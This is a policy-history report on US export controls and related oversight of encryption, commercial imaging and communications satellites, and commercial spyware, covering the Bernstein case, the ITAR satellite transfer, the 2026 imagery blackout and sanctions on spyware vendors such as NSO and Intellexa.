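The government dropped the condition when the two years ran out. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), which took effect on December 31, abolished the business plans and the six-monthly reviews. After one technical review, companies could sell most 56-bit products everywhere except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. They could also supply encryption of any strength to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and, in listed countries, to insurers, health providers and online shops. These categories were narrow; for example, a shop could use the exception to encrypt customers' orders but not messages between customers.

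In the same month, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement removed encryption from their general exemption for mass-market software and wrote a separate exemption for mass-market encryption products with keys of up to 64 bits. This relaxed the rules for weaker hardware, but it brought strong mass-market software under the common controls for the first time, so countries that had exempted it were now expected to control it.

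In the 1998 agreement, the United States persuaded other governments to bring their encryption export rules closer to its own. Within about a year, it had abandoned much of that policy and was allowing exports of any key length to private buyers abroad. By then American companies were worried that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members, and the Bureau promised not to leave American exporters at a disadvantage. The agreement could not stop governments from competing to help their own exporters.

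### Bernstein's free speech case

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not hash functions. He thought the distinction was absurd, because a hash function can easily be turned into an encryption system. To prove it, he wrote Snuffle, a program whose source code filled less than four printed pages, and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the code, for an English translation of the code and for his academic paper about it. It dropped its claim to the paper only after he sued in 1995.

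A federal district court held in 1996 that source code was speech and that the munitions rules were an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. By the time the case continued, the government had moved encryption controls to the Commerce Department. In 1997 the same court also struck down the Commerce rules, but it suspended its order while the government appealed.

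In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it, since a user could easily convert it into a working program. The majority answered that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that a text is still constitutionally protected if a computer can use it. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and courts could not review their decisions. The majority gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version that ordinary customers buy. The dissenting judge thought that the basic function of encryption source code was to control computers.

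In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The government rewrote its regulations before the rehearing, and the case went back to the district court, where Bernstein argued that the new rules were still unconstitutional. At a hearing in 2002 the government gave repeated assurances that his activities were legal, and in 2003 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. According to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), Patel said he could return if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement".

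Bernstein's case is therefore a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, because the appeals court's opinion has no legal force. The case's effect on policy is also hard to isolate. In the Department of Justice's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2002), government lawyers pointed out that Clinton had announced the 1996 transfer three weeks before the district court ruled against the munitions rules. The White House announced the later liberalisation on September 16, 1999, four months after Bernstein won on appeal. The lawsuit may have influenced that decision, but software companies had been pressing for the same change for years. The new rules removed the licence requirement that Bernstein had challenged, and did so before the larger group of judges could rule on it.

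### The 2000 rule and the duties that remain

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on January 14, 2000, and allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to non-government users, except in the seven countries excluded earlier. They still had to submit most products for a technical review, but they could ship to private buyers after 30 days unless the Bureau objected. Widely available retail products could go to foreign governments too, but other sales to governments still needed a licence.

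Programmers could publish free source code online without a review if they emailed the Bureau its web address or a copy of the code by the time they posted it. A 2002 rule extended this to all publicly available source code, even if commercial users had to pay for it.

The government had largely given up on delay, one of the two purposes that the National Research Council had identified, but had kept the other, the ability to monitor. Officials could not use the email notices to stop publication, but in 2002 the Department of Justice defended the notices as a "valuable head-start" for intelligence agencies that might later encounter an adversary using the same encryption.

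In 2010 BIS let companies ship less sensitive products immediately instead of waiting 30 days, and replaced their half-yearly sales reports with an annual list of products. BIS expected half-yearly reports to fall from about 400 a year to fewer than 100, according to Crowell & Moring's *Welcome Revisions to the Encryption Export Control Regulations*.

Today a company exporting an ordinary encryption product under the main exception can classify the product itself. If it does, it must include the product in a report due each February 1, as BIS's *License Exception ENC* explains. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742* requires the company to send the report to both BIS and an "Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, the NSA's headquarters. BIS must still classify more sensitive products, including some network equipment, unpublished source code and products customised for governments.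 Their makers also file half-yearly sales reports. The exception does not cover embargoed countries.

Power returned to the civilian side in 2000 rather than 1996, and only partly. Most companies no longer need permission to sell encryption abroad, but the government still learns what many of them are selling.

### What the controls achieved

The controls are often said to have failed, since strong encryption was available abroad despite them. By March 1996, a survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, and the company considered foreign products about as good as American ones. Anyone with an internet connection could download strong encryption. Major powers designed their own, which American export rules did not cover. There were also legal ways around the rules. For example, an American company could sell software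 without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and sell the product from its own country.

But the survey is weaker evidence than it seems of what people were using. Trusted Information Systems had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products for which it had brochures. When the National Research Council's committee read some of those brochures, it found serious weaknesses, such as keys one character long and a master password supplied by the vendor. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average.

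More importantly, most of the products were separate security tools that users had to find and install. A study by Commerce and the NSA, released in January 1996, found no foreign general-purpose software that included encryption. The greater threat to interception was encryption built into software people already used, much of which American companies made. The committee concluded that the controls had done much to slow the use of cryptography worldwide. Intelligence officials had never expected to stop it permanently, so by their standard the controls had some success.

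It is uncertain how much the controls delayed the use of encryption abroad. Part of the delay would probably have happened anyway, since few Americans used encryption either, even though they could legally buy any product. The committee could not determine how much the controls cost industry. Plausible estimates of the affected market ranged from several hundred million dollars a year to the value of all hardware and software that might include encryption. Nobody outside the government could weigh those losses against the intelligence gained, because the intelligence was secret.

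The controls therefore temporarily slowed the spread of mass-market encryption but failed to keep it from determined adversaries. That was a poor result for anyone worried mainly about hostile governments, but a better one for an agency monitoring large volumes of ordinary traffic. Much of the harm fell on people whom no intelligence agency was targeting, including Americans who wrongly believed that their browser's "secure" mode protected them.

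Some of the harm from the export controls appeared much later. Software makers had added weak "export-grade" modes to satisfy the rules, and many websites went on supporting them long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited these modes. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could make them use 512-bit keys, the maximum that the 1992 deal had allowed for exchanging secrets, and then break the keys and read the traffic.

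## Satellites: civilian licences, military vetoes and a transfer that was reversed

In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption and communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Encryption stayed at Commerce, but Congress sent satellites back to the State Department in 1999, after a scandal over launches in China, and did not allow their return to Commerce until 2013.

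Since 1984, a civilian agency has licensed satellites that photograph the Earth, and the Defense and State Departments have had a say in its decisions throughout. Imaging satellites therefore stayed under civilian licensing with an added veto, whereas oversight of communications satellites was transferred and later returned.

### Licences to photograph the Earth

In the early 1980s, American customers got satellite pictures from Landsat, a government programme. The Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984 let the Commerce Department hand Landsat over to a company and let private firms fly their own imaging satellites if they had a licence. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), Commerce's weather and ocean agency, issued the licences. Commerce had to consult the Defense Department on national security and the State Department on international obligations.

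The 1984 act did not create much of an industry. It required operators to offer their pictures to every customer on the same terms, so nobody could buy exclusive use, and no American company launched an imaging satellite under the act. In 1992 Congress replaced it with the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, which returned Landsat to government control and dropped the equal-terms rule for privately funded satellites.

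The security agencies worried about how sharp civilian satellite pictures could be. A picture's resolution is roughly the width of ground that each dot in it covers. Landsat's 30-metre resolution was enough to map a forest, but at one metre an analyst can count the aircraft on a runway, and for decades only spy satellites could take pictures that sharp. By the early 1990s a French company was selling 10-metre pictures and Russia was selling 2-metre ones. In March 1994 President Clinton signed a directive telling officials to look favourably on licence applications for satellites whose pictures would be no better than those foreigners sold or planned to sell. Within months American firms won licences for one-metre satellites, and the first, Ikonos, reached orbit in September 1999.

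In return, the companies had to keep a record of what their satellites photographed and let the government see it. They also had to accept *shutter control*, as it became known, which is the government's power to order a company to stop taking or distributing pictures of an area. The secretary of commerce gives the order, but under the directive the secretary of defense decides when national security is at risk, and the secretary of state decides when foreign policy is. Cabinet members who disagree can take the dispute to the president.

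Decisions about what companies could sell worked in much the same way. In the early 2010s, American firms could not sell pictures sharper than 50 centimetres to ordinary customers. According to Defense Daily's *Intel Community Agrees To Allow Industry To Sell High-Res Imagery, Clapper Says*, the intelligence agencies first had to agree among themselves. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, then sent their recommendation to the White House, and the Commerce, State and Defense Departments still had to give their views. In June 2014, Commerce approved the sale of pictures as sharp as 25 centimetres.

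### What the government used instead of shutter control

The government has never formally used shutter control, according to *Blind Spots* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026), but it has found other ways to keep satellite images from the public.

The first option was to buy the images. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. The Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all its images of the country, paying about $1.9 million for the first month, and kept the arrangement for about two months. The government didn't have to declare a threat to national security, and the company sold willingly, so it had nothing to appeal.

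The purchase also avoided the question of whether shutter control violates the First Amendment. No court has ruled on this, because the government has never issued a shutter control order for anyone to challenge. News organisations had argued since the 1980s that such an order would be a prior restraint, the same objection Daniel Bernstein raised against the encryption rules. A satellite company that sells pictures to newspapers could make that argument too, so CJR seems too confident in describing shutter control as largely safe from a First Amendment challenge because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a publisher.

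A 1996 provision, the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, bars American companies from selling pictures of Israel that are sharper than those available from other commercial sources. NOAA set the limit at two metres and applied it to the Palestinian territories as well. By about 2012, foreign competitors were selling half-metre pictures of the area. Two Oxford archaeologists, Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley, pointed out the gap in 2018, and NOAA kept the old limit until 2020, when it moved to 40 centimetres. The law had tied the restriction to foreign competition from the start, but this had little effect while NOAA was slow to check what competitors were selling.

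Contracts are the third substitute, and probably the most important now. A 2003 presidential policy told agencies to rely on commercial imagery as far as practical, and the government became the industry's main customer, though that income depends on yearly budgets. In September 2025 the House Intelligence Committee voted to restore money that the White House had cut from the spy satellite agency's commercial purchases (Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* (2025)). Vantor, formerly Maxar Technologies, works closely with the government and has long reserved the right to limit access during conflicts. After the Gaza war began in October 2023, Maxar and its competitor Planet Labs limited or delayed images of the area.

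Other governments have made similar arrangements. During the 1991 Gulf War, the French company Spot Image stopped selling pictures of the war zone to the public. In May 2024 Ukraine announced a memorandum with satellite companies it did not name, under which they would limit pictures of its territory that Russia might use.

### The 2020 rule

By the late 2010s, NOAA's licensing rules were badly out of date. Operators of dozens of foreign satellites were selling pictures that were still treated as sensitive under American licences. The Commerce Department proposed a replacement in 2019, but companies complained that it would class many ordinary satellites as "high-risk". The final rule, which took effect in July 2020, sorts satellites by who else sells comparable pictures.

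| Tier | Who already sells comparable pictures | Can Commerce order the company to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign companies | No |
| 2 | Only other American licensees | Yes |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes, and it can add temporary conditions |

The reasoning is that restricting an American satellite achieves nothing if customers can buy the same image abroad. Commerce compares factors such as resolution, the wavelengths a satellite records and how often it passes over the same place. If foreign competitors catch up, a satellite can move down a tier and no longer be subject to an order. CJR reports that any order must cover the "smallest area" and last "for the shortest period necessary".

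The government can restrict a new capability on third-tier satellites for up to three years, as Defense Daily's *NOAA Eliminates Certain Restrictions on Commercial Remote Sensing Companies* explains. NOAA lifted some of these restrictions in August 2023. The radar company Umbra, which benefited, released an image of a pineapple garden maze in Honolulu at a resolution of 16 centimetres.

This veto is unusual because it weakens automatically as foreign competition grows. The 1996 encryption rules, by contrast, let officials disregard foreign competition. But the 2020 rule binds the government only when it gives an order, so it doesn't stop officials from making requests.

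### Ukraine loses access in March 2025

In early March 2025 President Trump paused American aid and intelligence for Ukraine. The US government also suspended Ukrainian accounts on an online service that Maxar ran for it. Ukraine had used the service to view unclassified commercial satellite images that the US government had already paid for. Maxar restored access within days, after talks between the two governments (Коваленко (2025), in *Maxar відновила доступ до супутникових знімків для України*).

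As the customer, Washington controlled the accounts and could decide who used them, so it did not need shutter control or a change to anyone's licence. A country that depends on pictures bought by another government can lose access whenever that government chooses. Foreign governments evidently noticed, because companies such as Vantor then saw more interest from countries wanting "sovereign" satellites, just as several governments had already wanted alternatives to the American GPS navigation system.

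### The Middle East blackout of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran struck back at American bases in the Gulf. Planet Labs, a California company whose more than 200 satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day, was many reporters' main source of satellite images. In the first days of the war, its images helped news organisations show damage at American bases. They also helped show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this.

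On March 6 Planet began delaying the release of new pictures of the Gulf region by four days. On March 11 it lengthened the delay to fourteen days and added all of Iran. On April 4 it told customers that it would withhold pictures indefinitely, going back to March 9, and would release some case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Planet withheld the images after, it said, the government asked all satellite imagery providers to do so voluntarily. Vantor told Reuters that nobody in the government had contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing controls (Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). The government's role in the March delay is less clear. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside the government but had made the decision itself, without a government request or pressure (Payload, *Intel Authorization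 Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*). The government published no document naming the area, the end date or the official responsible. The Commerce Department and NOAA, which would have had to handle a formal order, declined to comment to CJR.

The 2020 rule required orders to be narrow and brief, and barred them for satellites with foreign equivalents. The request met neither condition, but it still worked. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite pictures to monitor conflicts, gives the most likely reason in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*, a *New York Times* opinion video (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026). He says requests influence satellite companies "because the American government is their biggest customer". Planet's defence and intelligence business had grown by more than half in the previous year.

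The request responded to a real danger, since Iran was firing at bases that housed American soldiers, and a recent picture of a base can show where aircraft are parked or whether the last missile hit. But CJR reported in May that there was no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company, and Iran had other sources. That month, Washington imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with satellite imagery. According to Ynetnews' *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026), American officials later said that Iran had obtained high-resolution Chinese pictures before missiles killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, but China denied involvement.

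The length of the blackout is harder to defend than the blackout itself. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem", since aircraft and launchers will usually have moved by then. Lair guessed that the motive for going further was embarrassment over what the pictures had revealed. The government gave no public explanation that would let anyone test his guess.

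The blackout did not keep the damage secret either. *The Washington Post* checked 109 of 128 satellite pictures published by Iranian state-affiliated media against lower-resolution pictures from the European Union's free Copernicus programme. It found at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites (Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). Other reporters bought pictures from Airbus in France for a few hundred dollars each. The blackout mostly hurt Planet's civilian customers, who include insurers, commodity traders, aid researchers and journalists. Investigators lost daily coverage in the first three days after a strike, when an independent picture is most useful.

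In early July Planet restored access to about 250,000 pictures taken since March 9, including pictures of nearly 800 military sites in Iran (Кенер, *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, 2026). The restoration was partial or temporary, because by the end of November Planet was limiting pictures of the Middle East at Washington's request, including Gaza and southern Lebanon, where such pictures help measure harm to civilians (Euronews, *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról*, 2026).

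Congress may turn these requests into rules. In July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would enforce restrictions on releasing "sensitive imagery that could harm national security". According to the committee's summary, the restrictions would apply only to companies under contract with the government. Payload, a space industry newsletter, interprets the bill more broadly, as ending the industry's ability to regulate itself. The difference may not matter much, since large American imagery companies depend on government contracts.

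The committee has also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report. It did not ask the Commerce Department, which has licensed the industry for four decades. Kevin O'Connell, who headed Commerce's space office when the 2020 rule came out, said that China could easily supply pictures of the same places.

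### Communications satellites and the Chinese rocket

Communications satellites relay television, telephone calls and data. Their military use is less obvious than that of imaging satellites, but the State Department originally controlled their export as munitions. The first Bush administration moved some models to the Commerce Department in 1992, and Clinton moved nearly all the rest in 1996. American makers wanted the change partly because many of their customers wanted cheap launches on Chinese rockets, which President Reagan had first allowed in 1988.

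In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral, veered off course seconds after lift-off and exploded on a hillside near the launch site. Insurers would not cover the next launch until outside experts had reviewed the Chinese explanation of the failure. Loral led the review, and the experts doubted that Chinese engineers had found the right fault in the rocket's guidance system. In May 1996 a draft of their report went to China before the State Department had cleared it.

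Rockets and long-range missiles use much of the same technology, so advice on fixing one can help fix the other. A Pentagon assessment concluded that the review had harmed national security. The matter became public in April 1998, along with the fact that Loral's chairman was one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. The House set up a committee under the California Republican Christopher Cox, which found that Loral and another satellite maker, Hughes, had given China information that could improve its missiles. Specialists at Stanford called the committee's work careless and its conclusions exaggerated. Loral settled with the government in 2002 for $20 million. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled the next year for $32 million.

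Before the committee finished, Congress passed a defence law, signed in October 1998, that put all satellites and their parts on the munitions list from March 15, 1999. For foreign launches, the law also required Defense Department monitors, at the companies' expense, and plans to protect technology. Some launches that Commerce had licensed had gone ahead without monitors. Before a satellite could be exported to China, the president had to certify to Congress that the export would not help Chinese missiles.

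Satellite export licensing moved entirely from Commerce to the State Department, which regulated television satellites under the same law as fighter jets. Companies needed approval before discussing technical details with foreign customers or insurers, even in allied countries. Larger sales had to go to Congress for review. The change had little effect on ordinary users of satellite services, because neither department had been protecting them. The Federal Communications Commission continued to license radio frequencies.

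### Lost sales and "ITAR-free" satellites

A single American part on the munitions list brought a foreign satellite under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), so a European company that wanted to use a Chinese rocket had a strong reason to buy no American parts.

The French company Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, built satellites that it advertised as "ITAR-free". A Long March rocket launched one in 2005 for a Hong Kong operator, and other launches followed for Chinese and Indonesian customers and, in 2011, for the European operator Eutelsat. Loral had built a satellite for a Chinese operator but could not get permission to ship it. It eventually sold the satellite to another company, which launched it on a European rocket in 2008.

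According to figures the industry usually cited, American companies' share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from about 63% in the late 1990s to about 42% by the mid-2000s. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, blamed export controls for $21 billion in lost revenue between 1999 and 2009.

It is hard to say how much of this the transfer caused. The telecommunications crash came soon after the new rules and wiped out many planned satellite networks. European manufacturers were merging into larger groups with government support, and would probably have won more business anyway. Customers also ordered only about twenty large communications satellites in a typical year, so a single order could move a country's share by five percentage points. ITAR-free satellites are better evidence of the rules' effect than the market figures, because their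 makers gave up American components specifically to avoid the American rules. Small American parts makers probably suffered most, because they could not replace lost foreign sales with Pentagon contracts as easily as the large manufacturers could.

Even the ITAR-free label proved unreliable. In 2013 the American electronics firm Aeroflex paid $8 million to settle charges that it had exported controlled parts without licences, including some that ended up in Chinese satellites. Thales Alenia said its suppliers had misled it and stopped offering the ITAR-free line.

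The transfer achieved one of its aims by closing the Chinese launch business to American satellites, but it could not undo whatever Chinese engineers had learned in 1996. Long March rockets went on to fly for more than a decade with almost no failures, carrying China's own satellites and those of customers who could avoid American parts.

### Why the return took fourteen years

Clinton had moved satellites to Commerce by changing regulations, which a president can do fairly quickly. Congress moved them back by statute and named satellites in the text, so no later president could undo the transfer without Congress. By contrast, the government only had to rewrite its own rules to give up most of its encryption controls in 2000.

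Few legislators wanted to be responsible for a change that opponents could describe as helping the Chinese army. The scandal had also made the companies asking for the change look careless. In 2009 the House passed a bill that would have let the president take satellites off the munitions list, except for exports to China, but the Senate never passed it.

The argument finally shifted in April 2012, when the Defense and State Departments delivered a risk assessment that Congress had requested. They reported that most communications satellites, and some less capable imaging satellites, could move to Commerce without harming national security. They also said the existing controls hurt American manufacturers and did not make the country safer. Satellite makers had been saying this for a decade, but legislators could vote for the change with less political risk once the Pentagon agreed.

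The defence law that President Obama signed on January 2, 2013, repealed the 1998 requirement. It kept the ban on exporting satellites to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, or launching them there. Keeping the ban removed the objection that had blocked earlier attempts at repeal. The Commerce Department took over export licensing for most communications satellites in November 2014. Manufacturers could then send many parts to allied countries without a licence, and a single American component no longer put an entire foreign satellite under the arms rules.

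The Defense and State Departments still review Commerce's satellite licences, and military satellites and the most capable imaging satellites stayed on the munitions list. American satellites still cannot fly on Chinese rockets. By the time Commerce got its authority back, access to Chinese rockets mattered less to American manufacturers than it had in 1996, because SpaceX was selling launches from Florida at prices competitive with China's.

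## Commercial spyware: from privacy complaints to trade blacklists and visa bans

Commercial spyware lets its buyer read someone else's phone or computer without the owner's knowledge. Private companies sell it in two separate markets. Jealous partners, suspicious parents and some employers buy *stalkerware*, a cheap app that the buyer usually has to install by hand. Police forces and intelligence services buy intrusion tools such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus can break into a phone from another country, sometimes without the owner tapping anything.

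The FTC has pursued stalkerware makers since 2019. No consumer agency policed the spyware sold to governments, so American security officials did not take over a civilian office's role when they began restricting those tools in 2021.

### What the FTC did about stalkerware

The FTC's first case, in October 2019, was against Retina-X Studios, which sold three apps for following another person's messages, photos and location. Buyers often had to disable the phone's protections to install them, and a hacker broke into the company's servers twice. The FTC let Retina-X stay in business if it required buyers to state a legitimate purpose, such as monitoring a child or an employee, and if its apps showed an icon that only a parent could remove, and only from a child's phone.

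The FTC was much harsher two years later with SpyFone, whose app secretly passed on a phone's photos, texts, web history and location. In 2018 a hacker obtained personal data on about 2,200 people from the company's server. According to the FTC (2021), SpyFone promised customers it would work with a security firm and the police but did not. The commissioners voted 5–0 to ban the company and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. Hunton's *FTC Bans Stalkerware App Company from the Surveillance Business* describes this as the agency's first market ban in a stalkerware case. SpyFone also had to delete the data it had collected illegally and warn the owners of monitored phones. The FTC later refused a petition to cancel or change the order, according to its case page, *In the Matter of Support King, LLC*.

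The people who received those warnings had never bought anything from SpyFone, but the FTC protected them because a company can injure consumers who are not its customers. In principle, the same reasoning could have covered an American whose phone was infected with Pegasus, even though NSO is a foreign company.

In practice, the FTC could do little about NSO. Most Pegasus targets lived abroad, and NSO said that it blocked its customers from attacking American numbers. Its buyers were governments that knew what they were getting, so no customer had been deceived, and a ban on selling to American consumers would not have affected its business. The FTC also could not easily force a company in Israel to hand over documents, and it had no authority over the foreign police forces that chose the targets.

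### The 2013 control on intrusion software

Governments first tried export controls. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added intrusion tools to their shared dual-use list, after journalists and researchers had found European surveillance products in the hands of repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software that is designed to evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and that also extracts data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

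The drafters controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, such as a police force's control server, and the technology for developing it. They left out the intrusion software itself, such as the spy program on a target's phone, because otherwise anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone would have been exporting a controlled item without a licence.

Unfortunately, the definition also fit ordinary security research. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a web browser. To prove that the flaw matters, they write an *exploit*, a short program that makes the browser run outside instructions, and send the browser's maker an explanation of how it works. The exploit is intrusion software under the definition, and the explanation is technology for developing it. If the maker's engineers are in Germany, sending them the explanation is an export. Telling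 a German colleague at the next desk also counts as one, called a *deemed export*.

European Union countries adopted the 2013 wording with little public protest, but the American draft, which BIS published in May 2015, met strong opposition. It required a licence for every destination except Canada, and BIS proposed to generally refuse licences for products that could exploit *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Companies sent more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences to discuss flaws with its own staff and outside researchers. BIS pointed out that publishing research would remain uncontrolled, but this did little to address the objection, because researchers normally tell the maker privately so that it can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it.

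BIS abandoned the draft that summer. In 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to change the text, but it didn't get the main changes until December 2017. The new text exempted technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. It also replaced the vague word "operation" with "command and control", which describes a spyware customer's server better than a security tester's laptop. BIS issued a US rule in October 2021, with a broad exception for sales to private buyers in most countries and tighter limits on sales to many governments.

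The renegotiation shows that security officials had written a rule about a technology they did not understand well enough, and that public commenters caught the mistake. But the American rule came almost eight years after the first agreement. Export controls also do not stop sales that a government is willing to license. Italy approved exports by Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company. Files leaked in 2015 showed that the company had sold to Sudan and Ethiopia, but Italy did not withdraw its general licence until 2016. Israel follows the Wassenaar lists, though it is not a member, and its defence ministry licensed NSO's sales.

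### The Entity List entries of 2021

In November 2021 the Commerce Department put four foreign companies on the Entity List: NSO, its Israeli competitor Candiru, the Russian company Positive Technologies and a small firm in Singapore. Commerce had concluded that NSO and Candiru supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. American firms that applied to supply them now faced the usual presumption of denial, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021).

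Spyware firms depend on American servers, software and phones to test their products, so a listing can hurt them. NSO was soon in financial trouble, and an American defence contractor dropped a plan to buy it after the White House objected. In the month of the listing, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its firms could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37. The listing was not the only cause of NSO's decline, since the company also had heavy debts and a terrible reputation, but it probably made both problems worse.

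Legislators of both parties still support using the tool. In September 2026 two Democratic senators and a Republican congressman asked Commerce to list three Indian companies that they accused of hacking Americans to influence lawsuits. Americans may still buy a listed company's products, so SC Media's *US lawmakers ask government to ban 3 hack-for-hire firms* (2026) slightly overstates the effect when it says a listing effectively bans American businesses from dealing with a company.

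Days after the NSO listing, an American government contractor signed a contract for Landmark, an NSO tool for locating phones. *The New York Times* revealed the contract in 2023. The White House had not known about it and asked the FBI to find out which agency was using the tool. The FBI found that it was using the tool itself. It ended the deal and said the contractor had misled it.

### What Executive Order 14093 forbids

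On March 27, 2023, President Biden signed an order on federal use of spyware. CircleID's *Biden Administration Bans Federal Agencies from Using Commercial Spyware* (2023) reports that the government knew by then of at least 50 employees, in ten countries, whose phones had been targeted.

Despite that title, the order is not a general ban. Under the text of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14093* (2023), an agency may not use commercial spyware operationally if it determines, from credible information, that the spyware poses significant security or counterintelligence risks to the US government, or significant risks of improper use by foreigners. The following facts can count against a product:

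- A foreign government or person has used it, or acquired it, to try to get into the devices of the US government or its staff.
- Its vendor keeps customers' data without permission, leaks US government information, or is under the control of foreigners who spy on the United States.
- Foreigners have used it, or another product from the same vendor, to intimidate journalists, activists or political opponents, or to track an American without legal safeguards.
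- Its vendor sells to governments that the State Department has credibly described as systematically repressive.

None of these facts triggers a prohibition automatically. The agency also has to consider whether the vendor knew of the risk and did something about it, for example by cancelling a customer's contract. A vendor that wants American business therefore has a reason to drop its worst clients.

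Before an agency uses a commercial spyware product, one of six officials must certify that it does not pose the risks that would bar its use. The six are the secretaries of defense and homeland security, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the directors of the CIA and the NSA. Only the attorney general can delegate the job, and only to the deputy attorney general. The agency must then explain its decision to the president's national security adviser and wait seven days, unless the adviser clears it sooner. Any of the six can also waive a prohibition for up to a year in "extraordinary circumstances" if there is no feasible alternative, but must notify the president within 72 hours.

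Agencies can buy any spyware for testing, research or defence. Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023) points out that the order does not address spyware the government makes for itself or mention state and local police. The director of national intelligence reviews the market twice a year in a classified assessment, and the government does not have to publish the names of forbidden products.

### Visa bans and sanctions

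The next two instruments targeted individuals. In February 2024 the State Department announced that it could refuse visas to anyone involved in misusing commercial spyware, including those who profit from the misuse, and to their spouses and children. In April it applied the policy to 13 people, whom it did not name because visa records are confidential.

The Treasury went further in March and September 2024, when it imposed sanctions on seven people and several companies tied to Intellexa, a consortium that sold Predator, a competitor to Pegasus. Sanctions freeze a target's American assets and prohibit almost all dealings with Americans, so foreign banks tend to avoid the target too.

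The measures differ a good deal in how visible they are and how a target can fight them.

| Instrument | What it stops | Who learns the names | How a target can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American goods, software and technology reaching the company | The public | Written request to a committee of officials |
| Executive Order 14093 | Federal agencies using risky spyware | Officials with access to the classified assessment | The order gives vendors no appeal |
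| Visa restrictions | Travel to the United States | Normally only the person refused | Almost no court review |
| Treasury sanctions | Nearly all dealings with Americans | The public | Petition to the Treasury, then a federal court |

None of these measures requires anyone to tell people that their phones have been hacked. SpyFone had to warn the owners of monitored phones, but victims of Pegasus or Predator usually find out from Apple, WhatsApp or a research group such as Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto.

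### The Pall Mall Process

American restrictions do not cover the rest of the market, which is large. Messieh (2024), in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, counted 435 companies, investors and other participants in 42 countries. A vendor that can no longer operate in one country can move to another, and Intellexa had companies in several European countries.

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, an international effort to address commercial hacking tools, in February 2024. Its main product is a voluntary code of practice for governments, agreed in Paris in April 2025. Governments that endorse the code promise to use hacking tools lawfully and under supervision, to control exports, and to consider refusing to buy from vendors whose products have enabled abuse. The code does not ban the trade in these tools and cannot be enforced.

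Twenty-one governments endorsed the code at first, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Ghana. Greece and Italy did too, though both have had spyware scandals. The United States was not in the first group, but the State Department said later that month that it would sign. Israel, which licenses NSO, did not endorse the code. Neither did India, Mexico or the United Arab Emirates, where researchers have documented Pegasus being used against individuals. The code therefore commits mainly the governments that were most willing to accept limits.

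### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO

In 2019 NSO's customers used WhatsApp to attack about 1,400 people's phones. WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, sued NSO in a California federal court for violating hacking law and WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO argued that it was immune because it worked for foreign governments, but an appeals court rejected that argument. In December 2024 the California court found NSO liable.

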